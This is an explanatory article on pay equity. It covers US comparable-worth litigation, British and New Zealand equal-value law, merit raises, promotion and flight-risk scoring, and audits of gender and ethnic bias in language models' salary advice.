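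The majority stressed that its decision was narrow. The guards' claim was "not based on the controversial concept of 'comparable worth'", because they were not asking a judge to decide what guarding women was worth. They alleged that the county had evaluated the jobs itself and then followed its evaluation only for the men. The Court did not rule on whether the allegation was true, or on what would happen if an employer scored its jobs and then ignored the scores for everyone.

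### Washington State scores its own jobs

Washington State law tied state employees' salaries to prevailing rates, which officials measured every two years by surveying about 2,700 public and private employers. In November 1973 Norm Schut, who led the state employees' union, wrote to Governor Dan Evans that basing pay on these surveys reproduced the private sector's discrimination against women in state salaries. Evans commissioned a study from Norman Willis, a management consultant, who delivered it in 1974.

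The study covered 62 job classes in which at least 70% of the employees were women and 59 in which at least 70% were men. It used four criteria, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees v. State of Washington* (1985): knowledge and skills (up to 280 points), mental demands (up to 140), accountability (up to 160) and working conditions (up to 20). A committee of mostly state officials agreed on the scores. Women's jobs paid about 20% less than men's jobs of comparable worth.

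The table shows some of the widest mismatches between scores and pay in *AFSCME v. Washington*. The examples come from Arnold and Ballman (1986), the Washington Secretary of State's *Pioneers in Pay Equity* and a history by the state employees' union, WFSE.

| Job held mostly by women | Points | Job held mostly by men | Points | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food service worker | 93 | Truck driver | 94 | $472 a month against $792 |
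| Clerk typist | 94 | Warehouse worker | 94 | Typist ten salary ranges lower |
| Secretary III | 210 | Traffic guide | 89 | Secretary slightly lower |
| Nurse practitioner | 385 | Boiler operator | 144 | $832 a month for both |

The weights are open to question because working conditions could contribute only 20 of the 600 points, or about 3%, while Chicha says most experts accept 5–15%. More credit for noise, dirt and danger would probably have raised the scores of men's jobs such as boiler operator and narrowed the measured gap, but it would not have removed the most striking mismatches. Even if working conditions had counted for 15%, and the boiler operator had received all of those points and the nurse practitioner none, she would still have scored well above him.

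For almost a decade the state knew about the gap and did little to close it. Evans put $7 million in his last budget to start raising women's pay. His successor, Dixy Lee Ray, removed the money despite a state surplus and compared the idea to mixing "apples with pumpkins and a can of worms". In 1977 the legislature told officials to publish a second salary schedule showing what comparable worth would require, separate from the salaries the state actually paid. By 1980 Ray had changed her mind and told legislators that the unfairness was too costly to continue.

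The union's national parent, the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), sued in July 1982 on behalf of about 15,500 workers. The next year the legislature promised to achieve comparable worth by 1993. It began with a raise of $100 a year for the jobs whose pay was furthest behind.

### The 1983 judgment

Judge Jack Tanner ruled for the union on both disparate impact and disparate treatment. He wrote that he did not need to decide what any job was worth, because the state had done so. He called the case a "failure to pay" case, much like *Gunther*. A copy of his opinion is in *JGR/Comparable Worth (1)*, a Reagan Library folder from the files of future Chief Justice John Roberts, then a White House lawyer.

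Tanner based his finding of intent on what officials had known and said. Two governors had publicly acknowledged the 20% gap, but the state had kept paying on the old scale. It had also advertised jobs in separate "male" and "female" newspaper columns as late as 1973. Tanner rejected the state's argument that it couldn't afford raises, because Title VII has no defence based on cost and the state had not used its earlier surplus to fix the problem. He ordered raises and back pay, which would have cost an estimated $840 million.

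Christine Gregoire, who led the state's defence and later became governor, had argued that the state had followed the market and that the scores were subjective. She asked how anyone could say objectively whether a nurse with her hand in vomit had worse conditions than a mechanic with his in axle grease. She also thought it wrong to punish state leaders for being curious enough to commission a study.

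Newman, Newell and Kirkman's *The Lessons of AFSCME v. State of Washington* presents the winning side's view after the judgment but before the appeal. Winn Newman had been the union's lead lawyer. The article argues that employers try to avoid wage discrimination cases by redefining the issue, and that an employer's failure to pay what a job is worth under its own study is relevant evidence of discrimination. The second claim was narrower than its opponents suggested, because a judge can accept such evidence without having to set everyone's wages. The judge must still decide how much a study proves if the employer never adopted it.

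### Judge Kennedy's reversal

In September 1985 three appeals judges overturned Tanner's ruling. Judge Anthony Kennedy, who joined the Supreme Court in 1988, wrote the opinion.

He first rejected the disparate impact claim, reasoning that such a claim could only challenge a specific, clearly defined practice, such as a height requirement or a test. Washington set salaries through surveys, hearings, recommendations, budgets and votes, and he found that a system responding to so many market forces was not a single practice. The union therefore had to prove intent to discriminate.

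Under Supreme Court precedent, intent meant that the state had chosen its pay policy at least partly because it would harm women, not just knowing that it would. Kennedy found no such motive in following prevailing rates, since the state "did not create the market disparity". He wrote that "neither law nor logic deems the free market system a suspect enterprise". A job's value to the employer is only one influence on its pay, because employers also have to consider how many people are willing to do the job and how strongly a union can bargain.

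The Ninth Circuit accepted that unequal pay for comparable jobs might be relevant to motive, but it also wanted independent evidence of discrimination. It dismissed the segregated advertisements as isolated incidents only indirectly connected to how the state set pay. It also noted that none of the named employees had testified about specific acts of discrimination against them.

Kennedy also rejected the argument that the state had bound itself by commissioning the study. He reasoned that another study with different factors or weights might reach a different result, and that employers should be free to weigh that possibility along with the market and union demands. Forcing employers to adopt the results of their studies would "penalize rather than commend" them for conducting them.

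The appeals court also said that Tanner had at times put the burden of proof on the wrong party and had excluded much of the state's evidence. The trial therefore never fully tested the state's explanation for the gap. The appeals court did not need to address these errors because it had already ruled for the state on the law.

### A settlement after the defeat

The union had lost, but its members still got large raises. Governor Booth Gardner had campaigned on a settlement, and George Masten, who ran the state union, wanted a result for them without more years in court. Newman wanted to take the case to the Supreme Court, and Masten had him fired.

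The two sides signed a settlement on 31 December 1985. The state agreed to raise pay in stages to at least 95% of a line drawn between the average wages for men's and women's jobs, and the workers gave up back pay and any further appeal. The Washington Secretary of State puts the raises at $482 million for about 35,000 workers, more than twice as many as the lawsuit covered. GAO later estimated the cost at $571 million.

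The case also helped campaigners elsewhere. The political scientist Michael McCann found that national press coverage of comparable worth rose steeply after the suit went to court. The publicity gave legislators a reason to use their power to require raises that Kennedy had said judges could not order. By 1989 public employers had spent an estimated $450 million on such raises, most of it in 20 states.

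### Illinois nurses and the question of motive

Two nursing associations and 21 state employees sued Illinois and attached a comparable worth study of about 100 pages to their 20-page complaint, according to Quimbee's *American Nurses' Association v. Illinois*. They insisted that theirs was not a comparable worth case, but the trial judge thought it was and dismissed it in a 1985 ruling, available on vLex.

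The Seventh Circuit revived the suit in *American Nurses' Ass'n v. State of Ill* (1986). Judge Richard Posner agreed with Kennedy that a state could legally pay market wages and decline to act on a study, even if it knew that women would earn less. But the nurses might also be alleging that Illinois had kept pay low in certain jobs because women held them, and if so, they deserved a chance to prove it. According to LSD.law's summary of the case, a pay gap between comparable jobs can support a claim only in combination with other evidence of intent.

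Federal courts' position has changed little since then. In a later opinion, available on FindLaw, the same court wrote that every court to consider liability under Title VII for unequal pay between comparable jobs had rejected the theory.

### Two choices that Kennedy treated as neutral

Following the market was also a policy choice by Washington State's legislature, although Kennedy's opinion treats it as something that happened to the state. Officials decided which employers to survey. The state had more than 3,000 job titles but surveyed pay for only a small number of benchmark jobs, and staff placed the other titles above or below those benchmarks. Many state salaries therefore seem to have depended partly on officials' own comparisons between jobs, which a survey of outside employers could not have supplied.

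Governments had also helped shape the labor market. Arnold and Ballman point out that state laws once barred women from mining, some heavy lifting and night work, and that the jobs stayed segregated after the laws ended. That history makes it harder to attribute the pay gap to supply and demand alone, though it does not make any one employer responsible for the whole gap.

The Supreme Court had already rejected market wages as an excuse for paying women less for equal work. Corning Glass Works paid its male night inspectors more than the women who inspected by day, even after allowing for the night shift, because men would not work for the women's rate. In 1974 the Court accepted that this made economic sense but held that it violated the Equal Pay Act. After Kennedy's ruling, however, an employer could still pay the lower market rate for a different job that mostly women do.

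There is a reasonable argument for the distinction. Inspectors on two shifts do the same work, so a difference in what men and women will accept is hard to separate from sex. Technicians may earn more than care assistants because of a shortage of technicians, and a judge can't easily work out how much of a $13 gap the shortage explains. But the employer often can, because it knows how long its vacancies stay open and how many people apply. A court could ask the employer to show how much scarcity matters, without deciding what either job is worth.

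Kennedy's point about job evaluation is stronger, because Madigan's experiment and New York's weights show that a different method can put the same job in a different grade. Washington had repeated its study, and Tanner found that the 20% gap persisted, but the later rounds also used Willis's method, so they were not an independent check. But a pay survey also depends on choices. The opinion treated the study's dependence on factors and weights as a reason not to bind the state to it, while the complexity of the market-based system helped protect that system from a disparate impact claim.

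The Civil Rights Act of 1991 later reduced that protection by letting an employee challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". This might help someone challenge a pay model whose inputs nobody can separate, but federal courts still have not accepted comparable worth.

Kennedy wanted to avoid deterring employers from studying their pay. Tanner's rule might well have deterred them, since a state that commissioned a study could end up owing $840 million. Kennedy's rule still gives employers a reason to avoid studies, though a weaker one. An employer that finds a gap has no duty under Title VII to close it, but its report may become evidence if other signs of discrimination emerge, a risk the employer can avoid by not doing a study. The Oregon guards could bring their claim in the form they did only because their county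 had apparently put a value on their jobs.

### Britain asks the employer to explain

British law goes further than Tanner did. Under the Equality Act 2010, a woman can claim the same pay as a man if they do similar work, if their employer's job evaluation study rated their jobs as equivalent, or if a tribunal finds that the jobs are of equal value. The employer then must show that a "material factor" other than sex explains the difference in pay.

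In *O'Brien v. Sim-Chem* (1980), a company had scored its jobs and told women their new grades, but withheld the new pay because of the government's wage restraint policy. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the women could claim equal pay based on the completed study. A 1982 ruling, *Arnold v. Beecham Group*, added that a study is complete only when the parties to it have accepted it as valid. An employer can therefore reject a bad study but cannot ignore scores it has accepted.

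A sound job evaluation study can also protect a British employer. If the study rates two jobs differently, a tribunal must normally accept that they are not of equal value, unless it suspects that the study was discriminatory or unreliable. This protection gives employers a reason to examine their pay that Title VII does not.

Following the market is also a weaker defence in Britain. In *Ratcliffe v. North Yorkshire County Council* (1995), a council had rated the work of its school catering assistants, nearly all women, as equal to men's jobs such as street cleaning. It later cut the women's pay to compete for a contract against a private caterer that paid less. The House of Lords ruled for the women on the grounds that the market rate was low because women did the work. Washington State's situation had been similar in the most important respects, since the women's jobs had equal scores but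 lower market pay.

Two claims against retailers have taken this argument into the private sector. In August 2024 an employment tribunal ruled for more than 3,500 current and former shop workers at the clothing chain Next, who earned less than its warehouse staff. The tribunal accepted that Next had followed market rates and had not deliberately favoured men. But women held more than three-quarters of the shop jobs and slightly under half of the warehouse jobs, so the policy put them at a disadvantage and Next had to justify it. The tribunal held that wanting to keep labour costs down was not sufficient justification. Next said it would appeal.

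In the case against the supermarket chain Asda, more than 60,000 shop workers, most of them women, compare themselves with workers in its mostly male distribution depots. In *Asda Stores v. Brierley* (2021), the UK Supreme Court decided that they could make that comparison even though the two groups worked at separate sites. In early 2025, a tribunal found that most of the shop jobs it had examined were of equal value to depot jobs. The remaining question was whether something other than sex explained the difference in pay. Asda says that retail and distribution are separate industries with their own market rates.

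The Asda workers brought their first claims in 2014 and took more than ten years to reach the final stage. Tribunals had to examine job descriptions in great detail. British courts have shown that they can compare very different jobs, but not that they can do it quickly or cheaply.

### New Zealand widens the right, then narrows it

Kristine Bartlett had worked in aged care for about 20 years and earned NZ$14.46 an hour at a TerraNova care home. The few men who did the same job got the same wage, so she had no claim under an ordinary reading of equal pay. Her union argued that the wage was low for everyone because care was women's work.

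In 2014 New Zealand's Court of Appeal ruled that the Equal Pay Act of 1972 could cover a care worker's claim. It said pay for work done mainly by women should be compared with what men would earn for work needing the same skill, effort and responsibility. If pay across the whole care sector might be too low, a court could look for comparisons outside it. The Denver nurses had asked for a similar comparison.

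The government, which funds most aged care, settled in 2017. It agreed to spend about NZ$2 billion over five years on raises for some 55,000 care and support workers. In 2020, Parliament set up a bargaining process for similar claims so that unions and employers could assess jobs together before going to court.

In May 2025 a new government pushed an amendment through Parliament in two days, without the usual committee stage. It ended 33 pending claims, including a new one for care and support workers. Claimants could start over only under stricter rules. Women must now make up at least 70% of an occupation's workforce, instead of 60%, and must have done so for ten years. Employees also have less freedom to choose which jobs to compare theirs with.

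Ministers said the comparisons had gone too far, citing librarians who had compared themselves with fisheries officers. That disagreement about method is a reason to set clearer rules for choosing comparisons, but it does not by itself justify cancelling claims people had made under the old rules. The government also expected to save NZ$12.8 billion over four years, much of it on wages it would otherwise have funded. Like Washington's legislature in 1977, New Zealand's Parliament was deciding whether the state should act on a comparison that might be expensive for it.

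### When software reports a gap

None of these cases involved pay software, so applying the rulings to it requires some inference. Suppose the hospital's software shows women earning an unexplained $4 an hour less than men after adjusting for job scores and experience.

The hospital should first work out how much of the gap is between people doing the same job. If a male technician earns more than an equally experienced woman doing equal work, an American hospital has to prove one of the Equal Pay Act's defences, even if it did not intend to discriminate. Showing that a model recommended both wages probably would not be enough. The hospital would have to identify what made the model recommend a higher wage for him, and show that this was a factor other than sex.

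A pay gap between care assistants and technicians is unlikely to break federal law by itself. The hospital would face greater legal risk if it applied its own figures unevenly. If the software recommended $26 for both jobs, but managers paid technicians $26 and care assistants $21, that would look a lot like what the Oregon guards alleged. The hospital can check for this by comparing how often, and by how much, managers depart from the recommended wage in men's and women's jobs. It should also have managers record their reasons at the time, because an explanation first given after a lawsuit will be less convincing.

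State law may be stricter. Arnold and Ballman counted well over a dozen states with some form of comparable worth standard in 1986, although most were narrower than federal law. Washington itself passed a stronger equal pay law in 2018.

In Britain, the same report could help the care assistants more. If the software scored both jobs on the demands they make, such as skill and effort, and the hospital accepted the results, a tribunal might well treat the scoring as a job evaluation study. Simply matching job titles to market rates probably would not qualify. Once the jobs counted as equal, the hospital would have to justify the $13 difference, and market rates would show only that other employers had the same gap. Records of unfilled technician vacancies would be better evidence. If the hospital could fill those vacancies at $28, it would struggle to justify paying $32.

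## Rating individuals for raises and promotions

Once the hospital has graded its jobs, it must still decide what to pay each person in a grade and whom to promote. Most employers base these decisions partly on a manager's yearly rating of each employee. *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (Castilla and Benard, 2010) cites a survey of 826 US firms in which the share using performance evaluations rose from about 45% in 1971 to more than 95% in 2002.

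### The merit matrix

A merit matrix is a table that converts a performance rating and a position in the pay range into a percentage raise. Suppose care assistants and technicians share a grade that pays $20 to $32 an hour. The hospital's matrix might look like this, with invented figures.

| Rating | Now earns $20–24 | Now earns $24–28 | Now earns $28–32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | 6% | 4.5% | 3% |
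| Good | 4.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Needs improvement | 1% | 0% | 0% |

A care assistant with a good rating who earns $22 an hour gets a 4.5% raise, or 99 cents. An outstanding colleague who earns $30 gets 3%, or 90 cents. The weaker performer gets the bigger raise because the hospital treats the middle of the pay range as the normal wage for someone competent. The colleague earning $30 is already well above that, perhaps because of good ratings in earlier years, while another employer could easily outbid the hospital for the one earning $22. The raise table therefore combines a policy about merit, in its rows, with a policy about how fast people should reach the middle of the range, in its columns.

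The matrix also has to fit a budget. If managers rate nearly everyone outstanding, the hospital must either shrink all the percentages or limit how many people can get the top rating. A limit turns the rating into a ranking, so a care assistant could do the same work as last year and drop to "good" because her colleagues had improved.

### Output, customers and cameras

An employer that distrusts managers' opinions can use measured output instead, such as the number of patients a care assistant attends to in a shift. That number also depends on how ill the patients are and how many colleagues came to work. It can also reflect favouritism if a manager decides who gets the assignments that make people look good. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl's *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work* analysed more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution where women received fewer promotions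 early in their careers. Differences in who got to lead project teams were crucial in explaining the gap. A model that counted projects led would have treated those assignments as the bankers' own achievements.

Sensor data can lead to the same kind of mistake. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a workplace software bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a company that put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans to evaluate drivers' safety. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost a bonus as a result. The cameras may have recorded the distance between the vehicles accurately, but the system attributed it to the wrong driver. An employer can look for this error by checking whether penalties follow the driver or stay with the route when drivers swap routes.

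The committee also lists customer ratings among the inputs to software that ranks workers. Patients notice things that managers often miss, such as whether a care assistant was gentle. But a patient who waits an hour because the ward is short-staffed may give a low rating to the assistant who finally arrives, and some patients will give lower ratings because of an assistant's accent or skin colour. Averaging the scores removes neither problem. When there are few ratings, one angry patient can also decide whether an assistant gets a bonus. Nineteen ratings of 5 and a single 1 average 4.8, which is too low if the bonus requires 4.85.

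### Unequal raises after equal ratings

Even a fair rating can lead to an unfair raise if someone has discretion over how ratings translate into raises. In *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers*, Castilla (2008) studied a large American service company where supervisors rated staff from 1 to 5 and more senior managers then set raises. The main analysis followed 5,104 employees, comparing people with the same rating, job title, work unit and supervisor, and adjusting for education, age and length of service.

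Women and minorities did not get lower ratings than white men once Castilla controlled for job and work unit, but they still got smaller raises. Salary growth was 0.4% lower for women than for men with the same rating, 0.5% lower for African American and Hispanic employees than for white employees, and 0.6% lower for employees born outside the United States.

Castilla illustrates the first figure with a man who gets a 10% raise every year and a woman who gets 9.96%. If both start at $10 an hour, she earns 10 cents an hour less after ten years. This probably understates the effect, because the regression predicts each year's salary from the previous year's, which makes the 0.4% a share of her salary, not of her raise. On that reading, her raise is about 9.6%, and after ten years she earns roughly a dollar an hour less. In the same regression, an outstanding rating raised salary by 1.8% compared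 with an average one, so the 0.4% penalty for being a woman was more than a fifth of the reward for outstanding work.

The managers who set the raises may have known things that the ratings left out, such as who had an outside offer. Castilla adjusted for each employee's likelihood of leaving and got similar results. The bias appeared in the size of raises, with no comparable bias in promotions or in whether people got a raise. Castilla attributes this difference to the fact that colleagues can see who moves up but rarely know the size of anyone else's raise, so managers had less reason to worry about justifying the amount.

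Castilla's later study, *Accounting for the Gap* (2015), supports that explanation. It covers almost 9,000 employees of a large private company, before and after senior managers introduced procedures to make pay decisions more transparent and hold people accountable for them. The gap in rewards between people with equal ratings shrank afterward. Because the study compared two periods in one company, other changes at the time may have contributed.

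Castilla and Benard tested whether talk of merit could make managers less fair. In their first experiment, 229 people, most of them business students with management experience, divided $1,000 in bonuses among three fictional consultants. Two of the consultants, Michael and Patricia, had equal ratings and similar comments from their supervisor, and the experimenters varied which of them got which comments. Some participants first read company values saying that raises and bonuses depended entirely on performance. They gave Michael $46 more than Patricia on average. The others read that managers decided raises and bonuses at their discretion, and gave Patricia $51 more than Michael.

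A second experiment, with 115 participants, changed the third consultant from a man to a woman and produced the same pattern. A third experiment brought the total to 445 participants, and those who read about merit again favoured the man. The effects on promotion recommendations were weaker. Castilla and Benard suggest that people who feel they are being fair may be less careful about their own biases, but did not test this.

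The results are less damaging to merit pay than the word "paradox" implies, because participants who read about managers' discretion favoured Patricia slightly more than the others favoured Michael. The experiments are good evidence that a company's stated values can influence bonus decisions, but they do not show that a company would pay Michael and Patricia equally if it never mentioned merit.

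Evidence from real firms in Japan is mixed. WIA Report's *Do Merit-Based Pay Systems Reduce the Gender Compensation Gap?* summarises a study of almost 400,000 employees at nearly 400 firms over 12 years. Firms with merit-based systems had a larger gap between men's and women's bonuses than firms that paid by seniority, but not a significantly larger gap in total annual earnings. Mun, one of the researchers, told the Illinois News Bureau that bonuses depend more directly on individual performance than base pay does. The study compared merit pay with seniority pay, so it does not replicate the experiments, in which the alternative was a manager's discretion.

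### Scoring people for promotion

Software can also score people for promotion. To build the score, a developer takes the hospital's records from a past year and picks an outcome that the hospital now knows, such as who became a ward manager over the next two years. The developer then fits a model that predicts this outcome from the earlier records and applies it to current staff, usually to produce a probability for each person. Developers call the outcome the target, and the choice of target determines what a high score means.

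| Target | Example at the hospital | What a high score rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Patients attended per shift | Past results, along with luck and easy assignments |
| A manager's rating | A 5 in the next review | The manager's good opinion |
| Promotion | Becoming a ward manager within two years | Resembling the people managers chose before |
| Success after promotion | A high rating as a ward manager | Potential, as the next boss judges it |
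| Resignation | Leaving within 12 months | Having somewhere else to go |

Each target reflects a different idea of merit, except the last, which has little to do with merit. Castilla's book *The Meritocracy Paradox* recommends defining merit clearly as the first step, according to MIT Sloan. An employer that buys a promotion score without asking about its target lets the vendor define merit.

Many employers already predict potential without software. A popular tool is the nine-box grid, on which managers rate each person's past performance and future potential as low, medium or high. *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) studies the ratings of 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain between 2011 and 2015. The table shows the percentages of men and of women in each box who were promoted each year, taken from the *Supplemental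 Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2025). The chain reserved the empty box for new hires.

| | Low performance | Medium performance | High performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High potential | – | Men 21, women 25 | Men 35, women 33 |
| Medium potential | Men 7, women 4 | Men 17, women 15 | Men 25, women 25 |
| Low potential | Men 3, women 3 | Men 9, women 8 | Men 8, women 6 |

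A medium performer with a high potential rating was about three times as likely to be promoted as a high performer with a low potential rating. Among people with low potential ratings, high performers were no more likely to be promoted than medium performers.

Men and women with the same performance and potential ratings had fairly similar chances of promotion, but managers rated men and women differently. Women were 7.4% more likely than men to get the top performance rating and 28% less likely to get the top potential rating. Each year, 11.0% of women and 12.6% of men were promoted. Differences in potential ratings accounted for about half of that gap, or a third of it after allowing for performance, age, length of service, race and location.

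Women got higher performance ratings the next year than men with the same potential ratings, whether or not they had been promoted. If the potential ratings had been accurate forecasts, the two groups should have performed equally well. The women's managers then gave them lower potential ratings again.

Performance ratings are opinions too, and managers might have inflated the women's. Benson and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the chain did not show employees their ratings. They also checked a more objective measure, hourly sales, for 1,062 sales workers. The women sold about 10% more per hour than the men, relative to goals that allowed for location, month and shift, but still had lower potential ratings.

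Simply abolishing the potential ratings would not have solved the chain's problem. In the researchers' simulations, ignoring both potential and sex nearly eliminated the promotion gap, but the people chosen later performed less well. The ratings were biased but still contained useful information. Raising the potential ratings of top-performing women closed the gap and improved later performance, though managers who knew of the adjustment might lower women's ratings to offset it.

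A promotion score trained on this chain's past promotions would have reproduced the gap. Training it on performance after promotion would be better, but that data exists only for people who were promoted. If managers held women to a higher standard, the data would include few of the women they wrongly turned down.

The pattern may extend beyond one retailer. In *The Paradox of Meritocracy*, Todorova reports that firms that rely more on ranking and rewarding performance attract more women to junior jobs but are less likely to promote women to senior ones. She suggests that such firms reward long hours and self-promotion. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern alone does not establish the cause.

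### Paying people not to leave

A flight-risk score predicts who will resign. Resignation is easier to define than potential, because the hospital knows who has left. The inputs might include time since the last raise, pay relative to the market and a recent change of manager. The California committee mentions Perceptyx, a product that uses staff surveys and personnel data to predict "retention risk" and which groups might unionise. The bill the committee was analysing, as it stood in June 2026, would ban employers from predicting workers' behaviour in order to make decisions about their pay or employment.

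Using the score to set raises can make commercial sense. The most that a retention raise is worth to the hospital is

value = cost of replacing the person × (chance of leaving without the raise − chance of leaving with it)

If replacing a technician costs $10,000 and a raise would cut the chance of her leaving from 35% to 25%, the raise is worth up to $1,000. But a flight-risk model estimates only the 35%, her chance of leaving without the raise. A technician who is moving abroad with her family may score 90%, and no raise the hospital could afford would keep her. To spend the money well, the hospital would need to predict how much a raise would change each person's decision, which is much harder.

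The retail chain also rated its employees' "risk of loss". Over the following year, 20.5% of people with a low rating left, compared with 34.7% of people with a high one. People with higher risk ratings later received higher potential ratings, more promotions and more pay than others with the same performance and potential. They performed no better, so the chain was rewarding them for having other job options, or at least for being willing to take them.

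Men benefited more from this. When a colleague under the same manager was promoted, men who weren't promoted became 32% more likely to leave than normal, compared with 12% for women with the same ratings. But risk ratings explained only 12–14% of the gap in potential ratings. Benson, Li and Shue (2025), in *Data and Code for: “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, name stereotyping as the other main mechanism.

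An employer that pays people more when they seem likely to leave encourages its staff to look for other jobs. The care assistant who never threatens to leave ends up paid less than an equally good colleague who does, and apps that set pay task by task can take the same logic further. If the hospital has to match an outside offer, it can pay a separate premium with an end date, as it might for a scarce skill. Managers then don't need to inflate someone's rating for potential to justify the money.

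### Prior salary

A merit matrix starts from what a person already earns, so someone hired at low pay can stay behind for years. Suppose the hospital hires two care assistants, one at $22 an hour and the other at $27 because she earned more in her last job. They do the same work and always get good ratings. Under the matrix above, the $5 gap shrinks to about $4.30 after three raises. If both got flat 3% raises, it would grow to about $5.50. Pay gaps also persisted at the company Castilla studied, where someone who earned 10% more than an otherwise similar colleague one year still earned about 9.8% more the next.

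Employers may ask applicants what they earn now to learn how another employer valued their work and to estimate how little they might accept. Either use of the answer can carry an earlier employer's underpayment into the new job.

Many American states now restrict questions about past pay. California's ban, in force since 2018, still allows applicants to volunteer the information. Applicants with high salaries have the most reason to do so, and an employer may then assume that the others earned less. Employers can also still ask what applicants hope to earn. *Closing the Gender Gap in Salary Increases* (Alfitian, Deversi and Sliwka, 2023) cites research which found that women ask for lower salaries than comparably qualified men, so asking this instead of asking about past pay may bring back part of the pay gap between them.

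Salary-history bans apply to hiring, so they do not stop the hospital from basing an employee's next raise on their current pay. To keep old salaries from determining new ones, the hospital has to base offers on the job's pay range, ignore salary figures that applicants volunteer, and give larger raises to employees who are low in the range for no good reason.

### A formula with room for managers

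The case for scoring people by rule is that managers may otherwise favour their friends or whoever complains most. Alfitian and colleagues cite US public school teachers, among whom a pay gap between men and women emerged only after flexible pay and individual negotiation replaced collective agreements. But rigid scales stop managers from rewarding good work that only they have seen. The researchers therefore tested a compromise at a large multinational technology firm, in an experiment with 623 managers and 8,951 employees during the January 2020 salary review.

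Under the firm's usual system, each manager got a budget worth the same percentage of every team member's salary and could divide it freely. For the experiment, the firm calculated a raise for each person with the formula

raise in money = k × (1 − p²)

where p is the person's position in the pay range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and k is an amount that depends on the range and the country. If k is $2,000, someone at the bottom gets $2,000, someone in the middle gets $1,500 and someone at the top gets nothing. The formula ignores both sex and performance. Each manager's budget was the total for the team, so money moved from well-paid teams to badly paid ones at no extra cost to the firm.

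One group of managers saw only their new budget. A second group also saw a range for each person, within 10% of the calculated raise, and a third saw the exact figure. All the managers could depart from the calculated raise and were supposed to consider performance.

Among managers who kept the usual system, women's raises were about 12% smaller than those of comparable men with the same job and position in the pay range. If a man got a 3% raise, a woman got about 2.6%. The gap appeared only in teams led by men. All three versions of the new system reduced it, and showing managers the exact figure eliminated it. The researchers checked three measures of performance and found no evidence that good performers lost out. Some managers disliked the change, particularly those who saw only a new budget and got no extra money from it.

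This result comes from one firm and one round of raises. Women there started out earning 2.3% less than comparable men, and equal raises do not close an existing gap. Still, the result is the strongest evidence here that a simple rule can make raises fairer while leaving managers some judgment.

The result may not apply to AI tools. The technology firm's managers got their recommendations from a short formula, and a model trained on past raises would probably have reproduced the gap. Recommending merit raises was the most common use of AI in Mercer's 2026 survey of US employers, but the survey's figures do not show how the tools arrive at a raise or whether the raises are fair.

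## Asking a language model for a salary figure

A manager or job applicant who asks a chatbot what a job should pay gets a number, but not a formula that anyone could check, like the one behind the technology firm's recommended raises. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) reports that Americans sent ChatGPT nearly three million messages a day about pay in January and February 2026. About a quarter of the questions the paper classified were calculations, such as turning an hourly wage into a yearly salary, but many asked what a particular job or employer pays.

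### How a chatbot arrives at a number

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. That text can include job advertisements, salary surveys and people's online complaints about their wages. When a manager asks what to offer a technician, the model builds its reply from likely next words, chosen partly at random, so the same question may return $62,000 once and $65,000 the next time. Software trained on an employer's payroll at least has a defined list of inputs, whereas a chatbot's figure can depend on anything in the question, including a name, and nobody has given it factors or weights.

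Developers then train the model further, for example to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. This can change how it treats different groups, and the change may vary with the type of question. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models résumés that differed only in name or pronouns. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men and generally rated women as better qualified, but most suggested paying women less. The researchers wondered whether models overcompensate when an answer could look biased. That would explain the hiring results, but the experiment did not test it. The data also come from a 2024 thesis on models that are now old.

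### Experiments that change only the person

To test for bias, researchers send a model the same question many times and change only the details about the person. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on four versions of ChatGPT. The researchers asked for an opening figure in a salary negotiation for a recent graduate joining Google as a program manager. They sent 395,200 queries in June 2024, varying the graduate's pronouns, degree subject and university, and asked both as the graduate and as the hiring manager.

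All four versions suggested salaries about 1% higher for "he/him" than for "she/her" when the graduate asked, but none showed a significant difference between "he" and "she" when the manager asked.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) used prompts in which an applicant for a junior or senior job in Denver asks what salary to request. Each prompt stated the applicant's sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and the researchers collected 30 answers for each combination. Across four models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 111 of 400 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. When the researchers instead told models to answer exam questions as a person of a given group, only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, so a model can look unbiased on one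 task and not on another.

The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that the models "consistently" did so. That is too strong, since nearly three-quarters of the comparisons, which also covered ethnicity and migration, showed no significant difference. The gaps were much more consistent when the researchers combined characteristics. A "male Asian expatriate" got higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. The researchers made this pair deliberately extreme by combining the groups with the highest and lowest averages, and "expatriate" and "refugee" may also suggest different careers.

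Two more audits appeared in late 2026. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 20,000 queries to each of four models, asking what salary a candidate should aim for and varying only the candidate's first name and pronouns. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested the employer's side. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior HR expert.

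| Audit | Whose side | Models | Extra suggested for men, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Applicant | Four ChatGPT versions from 2023–24 | $783 to $1,324 |
| Geiger and colleagues | Employer | The same four | −$551 to $331, none significant |
| Keita and colleagues | Employer | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral | $756 to $2,715 |
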